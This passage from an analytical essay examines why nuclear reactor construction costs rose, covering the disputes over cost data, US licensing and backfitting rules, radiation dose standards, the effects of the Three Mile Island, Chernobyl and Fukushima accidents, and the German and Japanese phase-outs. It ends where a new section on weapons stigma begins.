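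In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus argued that the pessimists had looked at too few countries. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58 percent of all reactors ever built. They found "no inherent cost escalation trend", according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked. The American increase was an outlier, most other countries had milder increases, and South Korea's costs fell continuously. Even in the United States, the St. Lucie-2 reactor in Florida took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while other plants took far longer and cost far more.

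Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, rejected the conclusion. Their main objections were that:

- Overnight cost leaves out interest, which grows when construction takes longer, so it understates the escalation.
- The French audit left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up spending, about 12 percent of the overnight total of €83 billion.
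- Small demonstration reactors and the early fixed-price plants, whose costs fell, say little about the 1,000-megawatt plants that came later.
- South Korea was the only country whose costs fell in the modern era, and its figures came from its own utility without an independent audit.

The French omission would change the trend only if the missing money went mainly to later reactors, and Koomey and colleagues do not show that it did. Their point about South Korea is more damaging, because the claim that costs need not rise relied heavily on that one country. *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, adds that the paper it criticizes gives the number of Korean reactors variously as 24, 25, 26 and 28, when 24 were operating in 2014, so some of the figures may have been estimates for unfinished plants. It also points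 out that "cost escalation" can mean either that each new plant costs more than the last or that one plant costs more than its owner budgeted. In its own sample of 180 reactors in seven countries, more than 97 percent went over budget, and the average overrun was 117 percent, compared with 8 percent for wind farms and 1 percent for solar plants.

Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied in *Apples and oranges* (2017) that their critics had confused the trend in plant costs with the gap between budget and final cost. They also argued that interest rates and financing arrangements differ so much between countries and periods that including them would obscure any trend in construction costs. Lovering had already said in an interview with Reimers, *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering* (2016), that American overnight costs rose even after allowing for longer construction times. She also said that her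 data showed rising costs in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan. The rise in Japan is consistent with stable costs there after 1980 if most of it came earlier.

The two sides therefore agree that costs rose in most countries and that the United States did unusually badly. Leaving out interest is reasonable when studying construction methods, but not when judging whether a utility could afford a reactor. South Korea's figures alone were too weak to settle whether rising costs are inevitable, but China's record, which neither side had, now provides a second and larger exception. Both countries relied on repeated designs and a steady stream of orders, which few American utilities had.

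### How much of the increase could come from fear

Fear could have raised costs only by changing what builders did, most obviously through regulation. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that the rise in American costs "reflected policy choice" and was never inevitable. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* attacks nuclear supporters who deny that regulation significantly affected costs. The evidence on labour and engineering supports the more modest claim that regulation had some effect, but it also shows that much of the increase came from other sources: late drawings, missing tools, larger reactors, untested designs and contracts that rewarded waste. Costs rose in France too, even though protesters there had little power.

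Even if fear-driven rules caused only part of the rise in cost, they could still have decided whether a utility built a reactor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plant's cost rises from $1,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt and that these rules cause 30 percent of the increase, or $600. Without them the plant would still have cost $2,400, more than double the original price. But if a coal plant costs $2,700, the rules are the reason the utility chooses coal. The share of the cost increase caused by fear is therefore not a measure of how many reactors fear prevented.

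A safety rule is also not proof of excessive fear, because regulators sometimes order changes to correct a real fault. The rules in these studies mostly concern accidents and construction quality. The main exception is a requirement that containment buildings withstand the impact of a commercial aircraft, which limits how thin engineers can make the concrete. That could guard against a deliberate attack as well as an accidental crash, but none of these researchers estimated what it costs.

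## How licensing and safety rules added cost and time

Meeting a new safety rule costs much less while a plant is being designed than when it is half built. American utilities often had to meet new rules during construction because regulators approved each plant twice, and the utilities spent most of their money between the two approvals.

### Two licences for one plant

A utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it. The NRC did not offer a single combined licence until 1989, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*.

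*Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a Congressional Budget Office paper, described how reactors were licensed just before Three Mile Island. The utility sent the NRC a preliminary safety report and an environmental report. NRC staff asked two rounds of questions, usually several hundred in all, and wrote their own evaluation for a committee of 15 outside experts to review. The staff also checked that the region needed the power and that the utility could pay for the plant. A three-member licensing board then held public hearings. Residents, campaign groups and state governments could take part as "intervenors", and if they lost they could appeal within the NRC and then go to court.

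Engineers had designed only 30 to 35 percent of the plant by the time the board granted the permit. They designed the rest during construction, and NRC staff reviewed the new drawings as they arrived. When the plant was nearly finished, the utility filed a final safety report and applied for its operating licence, and opponents could ask for another hearing.

Builders could therefore face new demands when a plant was half-built. NRC staff could reject a detail they had not seen before, or the agency could apply a new rule to work already done. A state could withhold its own approval, and opponents could raise fresh objections at the second hearing or sue. In its 1989 study, GAO noted that state and local organisations had delayed the start-up of two completed plants, Seabrook in New Hampshire and Shoreham on Long Island. At Shoreham, the state and the county argued that nobody could evacuate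 Long Island in an emergency.

Opponents of nuclear plants rarely won their arguments at construction permit hearings, but the arguments still took time. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) summarises the economist Linda Cohen's count of objections at these hearings. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections and accepted only four major ones. When someone objected that a plant could not prevent or contain an accident, the permit took about 11 months longer than others from the same year. Objections about environmental reviews added about six months. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, blamed the regulators' inability to settle how much risk was acceptable. Without an agreed standard, officials cannot quickly dismiss even a weak objection.

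### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

Construction permits issued in 1967 took an average of 10 months to review, compared with 21 months for those issued in 1971 and 35 months for those issued in 1972. Much of the last increase followed a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland.

Since January 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act had required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC kept the subject out of hearings announced before March 1971, and it accepted other agencies' word on matters such as water quality. On 23 July 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that this broke the law. (Some accounts wrongly credit the Supreme Court.)

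The judges paid special attention to plants that had a construction permit but no operating licence. The AEC had planned to wait until these plants were finished before ordering any environmental changes beyond what other laws required. By then, the judges reasoned, changes would cost so much that the final hearing might become "a hollow exercise". They told the AEC to consider seriously whether to pause construction and add environmental equipment to parts already built.

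The AEC did not appeal, and reactor licensing stopped for 18 months while it rewrote its procedures. Benson found that construction permits issued before the ruling took an average of 14 months to review. Applications already under review when the court ruled took 40 months, and later ones took 33. The ruling does not explain the whole increase, because review times had been rising since the late 1960s. Operating licence reviews also kept getting longer through the 1970s, even after the AEC had learned to produce environmental statements.

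### Backfitting and the Browns Ferry fire

Backfitting means imposing new safety requirements on plants already licensed or under construction. The fire at Browns Ferry, a TVA plant in Alabama, shows why regulators do it and why it costs so much. In March 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the seal around some electrical cables. The fire burned for hours and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems, and the operators had to improvise another way to cool it. Cables for supposedly independent systems ran close together, so one fire could disable several systems.

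An engineer can correct this fault on a drawing by moving a line, but in a finished plant workers have to reroute cables or build fire barriers around them, fit detectors and sprinklers, reseal the walls and test everything again. Ehrlich estimated the cost of the new fire rules at about $1 million per reactor, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the cost of a large reactor, which was generally more than $1.2 billion at the time. The estimate predates a stricter fire rule that the NRC issued in 1980.

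Other changes were more disruptive. In 1972 the AEC began 18 months of hearings on emergency core cooling systems, which keep a reactor from melting if it loses its normal coolant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, had challenged their reliability. The AEC then applied its new criteria to reactors that already had licences, which it rarely did with major rules. The owner of one reactor at Indian Point, New York, closed it rather than change its emergency cooling system.

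Regulators' advice to builders also kept changing. In 1970 their staff began issuing regulatory guides, which explain how a utility can satisfy the rules. Utilities do not have to follow the guides, but doing so makes approval quicker and more likely. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff (1981) counted 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. This count exaggerates the growth in rules because, as Benson points out, many of the early guides explained existing requirements. Revisions are better evidence that requirements were changing, and staff revised 30 guides in 1978 alone.

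The NRC was supposed to order a backfit only if it brought "substantial additional protection". According to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023), the test is now more exact, and a change must either be necessary for adequate protection of the public or have benefits that justify its costs.

### Two jumps in cost

In his essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Ted Nordhaus argues that regulation was the main reason reactors became so expensive. He points out that American costs rose in two steps, each just after a major change in the rules. Reactors finished after the Calvert Cliffs changes cost about 25 percent more than earlier ones and took over two years longer to build. Reactors that were under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and finished afterwards had 2.8 times the median overnight cost and 2.2 times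 the median construction time of reactors finished before it. After the accident, the NRC stopped issuing licences for a time and then imposed hundreds of new requirements. Pielke calls such mid-construction changes the best-documented cause of rising American costs. Because overnight cost leaves out interest, he attributes the increase to rework and redesign.

The effect of the first step is hard to separate from earlier cost increases. *Nuclear Plant Costs* (Davis, 2016) cites an AEC report that costs rose by 15 to 20 percent in the year to March 1968, three years before the ruling. The reasons included more expensive labour and materials, higher interest, and changing safety requirements.

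The second step has a different problem, because slow plants were more likely to be unfinished in 1979. Suppose two utilities started identical plants in 1970. One finished in seven years, while the other managed its project badly, took 14 years and spent three times as much. Only the second would count as a post-accident plant, so the accident would appear to have caused a gap that was due to bad management. This kind of sorting must explain some of the jump but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the steepest fall in nuclear construction workers' productivity also came just after the accident.

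The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* tried to separate the causes of rising costs at plants begun between 1966 and 1977. Other things being equal, a plant that took 1 percent longer to build had a 1.2 percent higher overnight cost. The analysts warned that time itself did not cause the increase, since a long schedule could reflect new rules, design changes or unproductive crews. Overnight cost also rose by about 9 percent for each year later that construction started. That figure combines the effects of stricter rules and growing experience, so it understates the effect of the rules if experience was cutting costs. The analysts could not tell how much of the increase came from regulators and how much from managers.

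### Regulators' share and builders' share

Several estimates from before the accident make the regulators' share of the added cost and time look small. Ehrlich studied 84 reactors under construction in 1977, which were running an average of 26 months late. Regulators, courts and referendums together accounted for 19 percent of the delay, and the NRC for no more than about two months per reactor. Lower demand forecasts accounted for 27 percent, financing for 19 percent and problems in managing construction for 18 percent. Davis cites a consultant's finding that only about 12 percent of change notices before the accident came from regulatory requirements. But that figure counts notices, and one regulatory change could cost more than dozens of others.

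These estimates are compatible with Nordhaus's strongest evidence, which comes from after 1979. The reactors Ehrlich studied were on average only 27 percent complete, so their most expensive changes were still to come. The 22 percent share that Forsyth and colleagues assigned to the regulator comes from a plant finished in 1987, but it leaves out any costs the rules imposed on all plants, because the best-managed plants used for comparison followed the same rules.

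Regulators also had reasons for many of the rules. Browns Ferry had a design fault, and the cooling hearings aired accusations that the AEC had silenced engineers on its staff who had doubts. Benson looked for a safety benefit in the reports that reactor owners filed between 1984 and 2020 on unplanned shutdowns, equipment failures and similar events. Reactors whose operating licences took 1 percent longer to review had about 0.4 percent fewer events per month. If that relationship held over large differences, a review twice as long would go with about a quarter fewer events. Benson does not claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement. Most of these events are minor, so the result cannot show whether the rules prevented enough harm to justify their cost.

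Political institutions may matter too. A town near a reactor bears most of the risk, while the benefits spread across the country, so countries with strong local governments may build more slowly. In Benson's *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022), a study of reactors worldwide, a one-standard-deviation increase in political decentralisation was associated with construction times about 9.5 percent longer, or eight months for a typical large reactor. The study did not measure cost. The link also disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model, perhaps because few countries built the same models or because the designs differed in ways the data missed. The evidence is suggestive at best, and eight months is short compared with the delays at American plants.

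Nordhaus also argues that the biggest costs come from reactor designs rather than paperwork. France's newest reactor type, the EPR, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and he thinks such features address health risks too small to observe. His argument depends on how dangerous small doses of radiation are.

### Radiation rules without a floor

The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose, however small the dose:

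R = k × D

The added risk of dying from cancer is often estimated at about 5 percent per sievert of radiation. At that rate, ten millisieverts, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years, would add 0.05 percentage points to a person's risk.

If every dose does some harm, so do doses below the legal limit. Regulators therefore added a second rule, ALARA, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". If a plant gives each of a million neighbours 0.01 millisieverts a year, the model implies half a death a year among them. A filter that halves the dose prevents 0.25 deaths a year, a second prevents 0.125, and a third prevents 0.0625. Each added filter prevents some deaths, so the model gives no point at which to stop. If doses below some threshold were harmless, the plant might not need even the first filter.

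How far ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") requires plants to reduce radiation exposure depends on what "reasonably" means. If regulators value a prevented death at $10 million and each filter costs $1 million a year, the first two filters are worth buying because their benefits are $2.5 million and $1.25 million, but the third is not because its benefit is $625,000. Without an agreed price, a regulator can always ask for one more improvement. Even with an agreed price, the exposure level considered reasonable falls whenever filters get cheaper.

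Studies of people exposed to high doses, including survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, show that radiation causes cancer. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that the effect of low doses is much harder to detect, because about one person in five dies of cancer anyway. To detect the extra 0.05 percentage points from ten millisieverts, researchers would need two groups of roughly five million people each. At 100 millisieverts, about 50,000 in each group would be enough. Below a few millisieverts, epidemiologists can hardly tell whether risk rises in a straight line with dose or begins only above a threshold, so the straight-line model is a cautious extrapolation.

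In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. The NRC's proposal of July 2026 keeps the model and the existing dose limits but drops ALARA. Operators would instead have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limits, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026). The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA for its own facilities. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the NRC accepts the science behind ALARA while dropping the rule that follows from it. Public comment closed on 31 August 2026, and the NRC planned to issue final rules in November, according to the American Institute of Physics.

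Dropping ALARA would probably do little to make large reactors cheaper. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters he expected no major changes at existing large plants, though clearer rules might help companies designing small ones. Cohen found that objections about routine radiation had no measurable effect on how long a construction permit took, while objections about accidents had the largest effect. The rules that slowed construction mostly aimed to prevent rare, large releases, which would be dangerous even if small doses were harmless.

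### Which fear the rules answered

Ehrlich also recorded the causes of delay for 24 reactor projects that received construction permits in the mid-1970s. Many projects had more than one cause.

| Cause of delay in licensing | Projects |
|---|---|
| Reactor design, including emergency cooling | 8 |
| Geology and earthquakes | 7 |
| Containing radiation | 6 |
| Public participation | 6 |
| Slow agencies or missing data | 5 |
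| Weather and water | 3 |
| The utility's finances or management | 3 |
| Other government bodies | 3 |
| Accidents with an outside cause, such as an aircraft crash | 2 |
| Other features of the site | 2 |
| Antitrust | 1 |
| Doubts about the need for power | 1 |

The list is mostly about accidents and the environment and does not include sabotage or theft. Plant security did come up at hearings. Cohen found that objections about quality assurance, evacuation plans or security added about seven months, but she grouped the three together, so it is unclear from her figure how much of the delay came from security.

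The clearest rules against deliberate misuse are the NRC's security orders after the attacks of September 2001. They came 23 years after the last reactor order of the original boom, so they cannot have caused the stall, but they do make plants more expensive to run. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor employs 200 guards, including those it had before 2001, at $150,000 a year each. Its guards would cost $30 million a year, or about $3.80 per megawatt-hour if the reactor runs 90 percent of the time. That could matter to an old plant competing with cheap gas, but it is far too small to explain why construction costs tripled. For a 100-megawatt reactor, the same guards would cost $38 per megawatt-hour, so security rules could matter much more for the small reactors that companies now want to build.

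## What reactor accidents did to nuclear construction

Most of the safety rules that slowed American reactor construction aimed to prevent accidents, and three accidents gave the public something definite to fear. The accidents also let researchers measure the effects of that fear. Because each accident was unplanned and has a known date, economists can treat it as a natural experiment and compare construction before and after it. The comparison works only if nothing else that matters to builders changed at about the same time.

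### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, a pump that supplied cooling water at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat for days after shutdown. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel did not show this. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the steel vessel around it held. The same kind of valve had failed 18 months earlier at another American plant, but the warning never reached other operators, according to *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013).

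Little radiation escaped at Three Mile Island. People in the area received an average of 0.017 millisieverts, less than two days of natural background radiation, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024). Csereklyei gives 0.08 millisieverts for people within 16 kilometres. If a million people received the lower dose, the linear no-threshold model would predict about one extra cancer death among them. Studies have found no effect on health.

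Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On 26 April 1986 operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. They let the reactor's power fall too low, and to raise it again they pulled out nearly all of its more than 200 control rods, which slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. When cooling water boils away, the chain reaction weakens in most Western reactors, but at Chernobyl it sped up. Power rose to perhaps 100 times the planned level, explosions blew the reactor open, and graphite in the core burned for ten days. The plant had no proper containment building. The authorities moved about 115,000 people in the first weeks and 200,000 more later.

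The explosions and very high doses of radiation at Chernobyl killed a few dozen people. The accident also caused up to 4,000 cases of thyroid cancer, mostly in people who were small children at the time, and nearly all patients with this cancer survive. The World Health Organization expected about 2,200 radiation deaths among 200,000 clean-up workers. A later estimate put their average dose at about 117 millisieverts. At the commonly used risk of 5 percent per sievert, that implies about 1,200 deaths (200,000 × 0.117 × 0.05), so the choice of risk factor alone can change the estimate by nearly half.

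The effect of tiny doses on Europeans is a much larger source of uncertainty. If 100 million people each received one extra millisievert, the linear model would predict 5,000 deaths, and a model with a safe threshold would predict none. No survey could show which model is right, so published totals for Chernobyl range from a few thousand deaths to tens of thousands.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. A 14-metre tsunami then came over the plant's 5.7-metre sea wall and flooded its backup generators. Three reactor cores melted and hydrogen explosions followed. The plant released between 8 and 31 percent as much radioactivity as Chernobyl had, according to estimates Csereklyei collected. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre, but it stood higher, behind a 14.7-metre wall, and shut down safely.

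The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation expects no detectable increase in illness among the Japanese public from the radiation released at Fukushima. Among the 174 workers with the highest doses, it expects two or three cancers in addition to the roughly 70 expected anyway. The evacuation did more harm. Japan's government attributes 2,313 deaths among some 170,000 evacuees to the disaster but not to radiation, and most of the dead were elderly. In the two worst-affected towns, evacuation spared people about 40 millisieverts each. Even if it had spared every evacuee that much, it would have prevented only about 340 deaths under the linear model of radiation risk. Officials could not have known in March 2011 that evacuation would do more harm, when the release might still have grown.

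### Construction starts in 31 countries

Csereklyei tested whether accidents changed how much nuclear capacity 31 countries began to build each year from 1965 to 2009. She predicted each country's construction starts from its starts and energy use the year before, then looked for a further drop after each accident. Because an accident might affect construction for two years in one country and twenty in another, she tried 30,504 combinations of durations for each country and kept the one that fitted best.

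One study found no worldwide effect of Three Mile Island on construction starts. It estimated that Chernobyl reduced starts to about 44 percent of what they would otherwise have been, or about 58 percent if starts were already declining steadily. The direction of the Chernobyl effect is more reliable than its size, because in more than half of the study's observations a country started no reactors.

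Csereklyei's search for the best fit also tends to pick up coincidences. It linked a 1969 accident at Lucens, a Swiss reactor, to a lasting effect on construction in China and Russia, which she finds implausible. For the United States, she found a strong negative effect of Three Mile Island that lasted until 2009. But American builders had started no new reactors since 1977, so the 1979 accident cannot have begun that gap, although it may have prolonged it. Researchers also disagree about the rest of the world. In 2012 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reduced construction.

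Chernobyl's effect on reactor construction is hard to separate from the effect of cheap oil. Saudi Arabia had tripled its oil output in 1985, and the price of oil collapsed just as the accident happened. Cheap fuel weakens the case for building a reactor even without fear of accidents. Csereklyei controlled for energy use but not for fuel prices. France, where she measured one of the largest drops, already made 65 to 70 percent of its electricity from reactors and had little room for more.

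The differences between countries are easier to connect with fear. Italy closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum. The measured effect of Chernobyl faded in China by 1995 and in South Korea by 2005, never appeared in Japan, and was still present in Germany and Belgium in 2009. The distance from Chernobyl to a country's capital did not predict how long the effect lasted, so domestic politics probably mattered more than fallout. Politicians did not always follow through. Swedes voted in 1980, after Three Mile Island, to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but about two-thirds of their reactors were still running at the end of 2010.

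### Openings and orders give different dates

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) counted operating reactors instead of construction starts. They followed 34 countries and sorted them by how democratic they were in 1985, when democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors.

| Countries | Average yearly growth in reactors per country | Change after Chernobyl |
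|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| 15 democracies | 0.30 | −0.70 |
| 19 others | 0.13 | +0.01 |

In estimates that allow each country its own long-run trend, growth fell in both groups, by 1.01 reactors a year in democracies and 0.30 in other countries. Democracies had also been building faster, so their growth had more room to fall.

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors more than a decade before Chernobyl. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, nevertheless concludes that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States. It bases this on a count in which the number of American reactors kept growing after Three Mile Island and stopped growing only after Chernobyl.

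The two counts differ because a reactor opens about ten years after its utility commits to it. When the Three Mile Island accident happened, American utilities had 94 reactors under construction, according to Poberejsky and Gex. They finished 52 of these in the 1980s and 1990s and cancelled the other 42. A reactor that received its construction permit in 1974 would typically have opened around 1984, or several years later if it was delayed. Openings were bound to decline in the late 1980s even without Chernobyl, because utilities were running out of reactors to finish. A statistical break in 1986 is therefore not enough to separate the effect of Chernobyl from the effect of the backlog ending.

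Reactor orders are a better guide than construction starts to when US utilities lost interest. Construction starts better measure Chernobyl's effect in countries that were still launching projects in the 1980s, because a government can postpone a project the week after an accident.

The Three Mile Island accident had its clearest effect on American plants still under construction. Utilities abandoned 32 unfinished reactors between 1980 and 1984, which they had almost never done before. Falling demand forecasts and very high interest rates contributed, but utilities with unfinished reactors in 1979 also had to meet the safety requirements that followed the accident.

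### How rival energy interests used the fear

Makarin and colleagues argue that coal, oil and gas interests turned public alarm into policy. Nuclear power threatened their sales, and they had opposed it long before any famous accident. In the 1960s coal companies, miners' unions and railways formed a joint lobby against federal support for reactors. In 1970 the head of an oil company gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that opposed nuclear power.

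To see whether Chernobyl made such efforts more effective, the economists matched donations from 381 fossil-fuel companies with votes on nuclear bills in Congress from 1979 to 2014. Members who received more of this money were less likely to vote for nuclear power, but only after the accident and mainly on bills that passed or failed narrowly. Newspapers that depended more on fossil-fuel advertising also printed more articles against nuclear power in the months after the accident, although the companies had not bought more advertisements.

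Fossil-fuel companies' donations rose by about 40 percent relative to those of other companies in the 1986 election cycle, but the estimate is only weakly significant. The increase came from more companies giving, not from larger gifts.

The British evidence is clearer, because miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, these members each made an extra 0.13 anti-nuclear speeches a month. The average for all members was 0.02 a month. The sponsored members did not speak more often about hospitals, clean water or nuclear weapons, so general worry about public safety does not explain the change. The miners had lost a long strike the year before Chernobyl, and the Conservative government saw nuclear power as a way to rely less on them.

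These results show that fear made lobbying more effective, but not that lobbying stopped reactors. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear matters, and by 1986 no American utility was ordering a reactor that Congress could have blocked. Companies may also have given money to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier summary of the same project, reported that construction slowed more in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Lobbying could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that countries with plenty of cheap coal or gas had less need of reactors.

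### The lives lost to dirtier air

Without new reactors, countries burned more coal and gas. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl cost 318 million years of life worldwide, through air pollution. They multiplied two figures. The first is the number of missing plants:

0.301 fewer reactors a year × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389

The second figure is about 816,000 life-years saved per plant, which they derived from satellite measurements of the air over nearby cities between 2001 and 2020.

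They warn readers not to take the total literally, and it is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate. The statistical margin on the first figure alone allows anything from about 55 million to 580 million life-years. The calculation counts each missing reactor as a missing plant, though many plants have several reactors. It also assumes that construction would have continued at its earlier pace and that Chernobyl caused the whole shortfall, including the part that came from orders cancelled in the 1970s.

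Their estimate of 141 million life-years lost in the United States looks too high. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that nuclear power could have prevented about 2.3 million American deaths, in a scenario with even more reactor capacity. Together, these figures imply 61 years lost per death, which is not credible because air pollution mostly kills older people. The true loss could be several times smaller and still be far greater than the loss of life from all three accidents.

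Makarin and colleagues could not estimate how many accidents the reactors that were never built would have had, so they draw no conclusion about whether the slowdown did more harm than good. They found that democracies kept older reactors running longer, and older reactors have more incidents. Fear of accidents may therefore have made the remaining plants slightly more dangerous.

### Would reactors have powered America?

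Poberejsky and Gex make the strongest claim about the effect of an accident. They calculate that without Three Mile Island, reactors would supply about 94 percent of American electricity instead of 18 percent, and the country would have stopped burning coal for power by 2002.

Researchers estimated the effect of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident using a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries with the weights chosen so that its reactor count followed the American one before 1979. By 2020 the synthetic control had 284 reactors and the United States had 96. The researchers attribute the difference of 188 reactors to the accident.

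They also found that the number of new patents worldwide each year for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources" fell from about 250 to about 30 after 1979. In the past, reactors started in years with more of these patents had been larger, by nearly 7 megawatts per patent. They infer that if patenting had continued, a new reactor would now produce about 4,000 megawatts instead of 1,250.

Finally, they multiplied more reactors by bigger reactors and got about 450,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, nearly enough for the whole country.

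The patent step fails because it relies on a class that doesn't include fission reactors. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *CPC definition G21H* (2025), the class covers devices such as atomic batteries, which draw power from decaying isotopes, and explicitly excludes fission reactors. Reactor patents belong to a different class, which kept growing after 1979 and had no measurable link with reactor size in the paper's own results. The correlation between G21H patents and reactor size is probably a coincidence, since both grew until the late 1970s and then stopped. A 4,000-megawatt reactor would also be more than twice as large as any completed so far.

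This step accounts for about 70 percent of the extra capacity. Without it, the paper's figure is about 200,000 megawatts, which would meet roughly 40 percent of American demand.

Even that smaller claim depends on the first step, which attributes every difference after 1979 to the accident. American utilities had been cancelling reactors for years before it. The comparison is chiefly with France, Japan and the Soviet Union, which kept building under strong state direction. It excludes Belgium, Spain and Sweden because they also cut back. A comparison with countries that carried on will always find a large gap. Three Mile Island may account for some of the missing 200 reactors, but the estimate cannot show how many.

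### What Germany and Japan gave up

Closures after Fukushima are better evidence of an accident's effect than missing orders, because the reactors were already running. Germany decided in 2000 to phase out nuclear power but extended its reactors' lives in 2010. Within days of the accident, the government suspended the extension. It soon closed eight of the country's 17 reactors permanently and set a 2022 deadline for closing the rest. Many Germans already wanted the reactors closed, and fear after the accident made it happen sooner.

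Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power station records and machine learning to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. The closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quoted a higher figure from an earlier draft, $12 billion a year and 1,100 deaths.

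These figures allow a rough test for distortion, meaning lost benefits larger than the harm prevented. Japan's government estimated the cost of dealing with Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly €150 billion. To justify losing €3 billion a year, the closures would have to cut the yearly chance of such an accident by 2 percentage points (3/150). To justify losing €8 billion a year, they would have to cut it by more than 5 points.

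By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years and had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, the ten or so German reactors in the study would have one about every 700 years, or a 0.14 percent chance each year. The closures therefore cost at least 14 times as much as the harm they prevented, unless a German accident would cost more than €2 trillion. That is possible in a densely populated country, but the calculation already assumes that German reactors were as dangerous as the world average, which includes Chernobyl. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger to justify the policy.

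Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a few months later than planned because Russia had cut gas supplies to the country, and has not reopened any. In March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the German president of the European Commission, called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake", according to The Loop's *Nuclear legitimacy is back, but geopolitical fragmentation limits deployment*.

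Japan went further at first, stopping all 54 of its reactors within about a year. They had supplied about 30 percent of its electricity. Research that Poberejsky and Gex cite attributes about 4,500 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014 to the higher electricity prices that followed, and about 23,000 deaths by 2017 to avoidable air pollution. Unlike Germany, Japan kept the option of restarting its reactors. Twelve were running again by February 2024, and one at Onagawa, the plant that had survived the tsunami, restarted later that year, but many of the others were still idle in 2026.

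### Fear of accidents and fear of misuse

Germany and Japan show that fear alone can shut down a working technology, at a cost far above any likely benefit. People in both countries feared an accident. Nobody had attacked a reactor or stolen its plutonium, and the studies of reactor construction measure only responses to meltdowns.

Fear of accidents and fear of weapons proliferation may affect nuclear power differently. After a meltdown, people who live near similar plants can demand that their government close them, and rival industries can use the alarm too, as British miners' unions did. But closing domestic plants would not stop a foreign government from turning reactor fuel into a bomb. The obvious remedy for that danger is to restrict exports and fuel technology, which may slow nuclear power abroad without stopping any reactors at home.

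Weapons played a part in one of the accidents, Chernobyl. Soviet engineers designed that type of reactor so that operators could refuel it while it ran and extract plutonium for warheads, and Csereklyei argues that this made it less safe. But the public reacted to the radiation, and a purely civilian reactor that released as much would probably have frightened people just as badly.

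## Whether the link with nuclear weapons turned the public against nuclear power

People may fear a leaking reactor so much because they associate nuclear power with atomic bombs. The world learned about atomic energy when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, more than a decade before the first commercial power stations opened. Weapons stigma is aversion to civilian nuclear power that comes from this association. If the stigma is strong, the alarm after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl was partly alarm about bombs, and a technology with the same accidents but no military past would have frightened people less.

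The case that stigma held back nuclear power makes four claims:

- People heard about the bomb before they heard about reactors.
- They carried their images of the bomb over to reactors.
- As a result, they dislike reactors more than the accident record justifies.
- Governments and utilities therefore built fewer reactors.

The order of events is undisputed. The other claims need separate evidence, because someone could picture a mushroom cloud on hearing the word "nuclear" and still support nuclear power.

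### Old stories and new bombs

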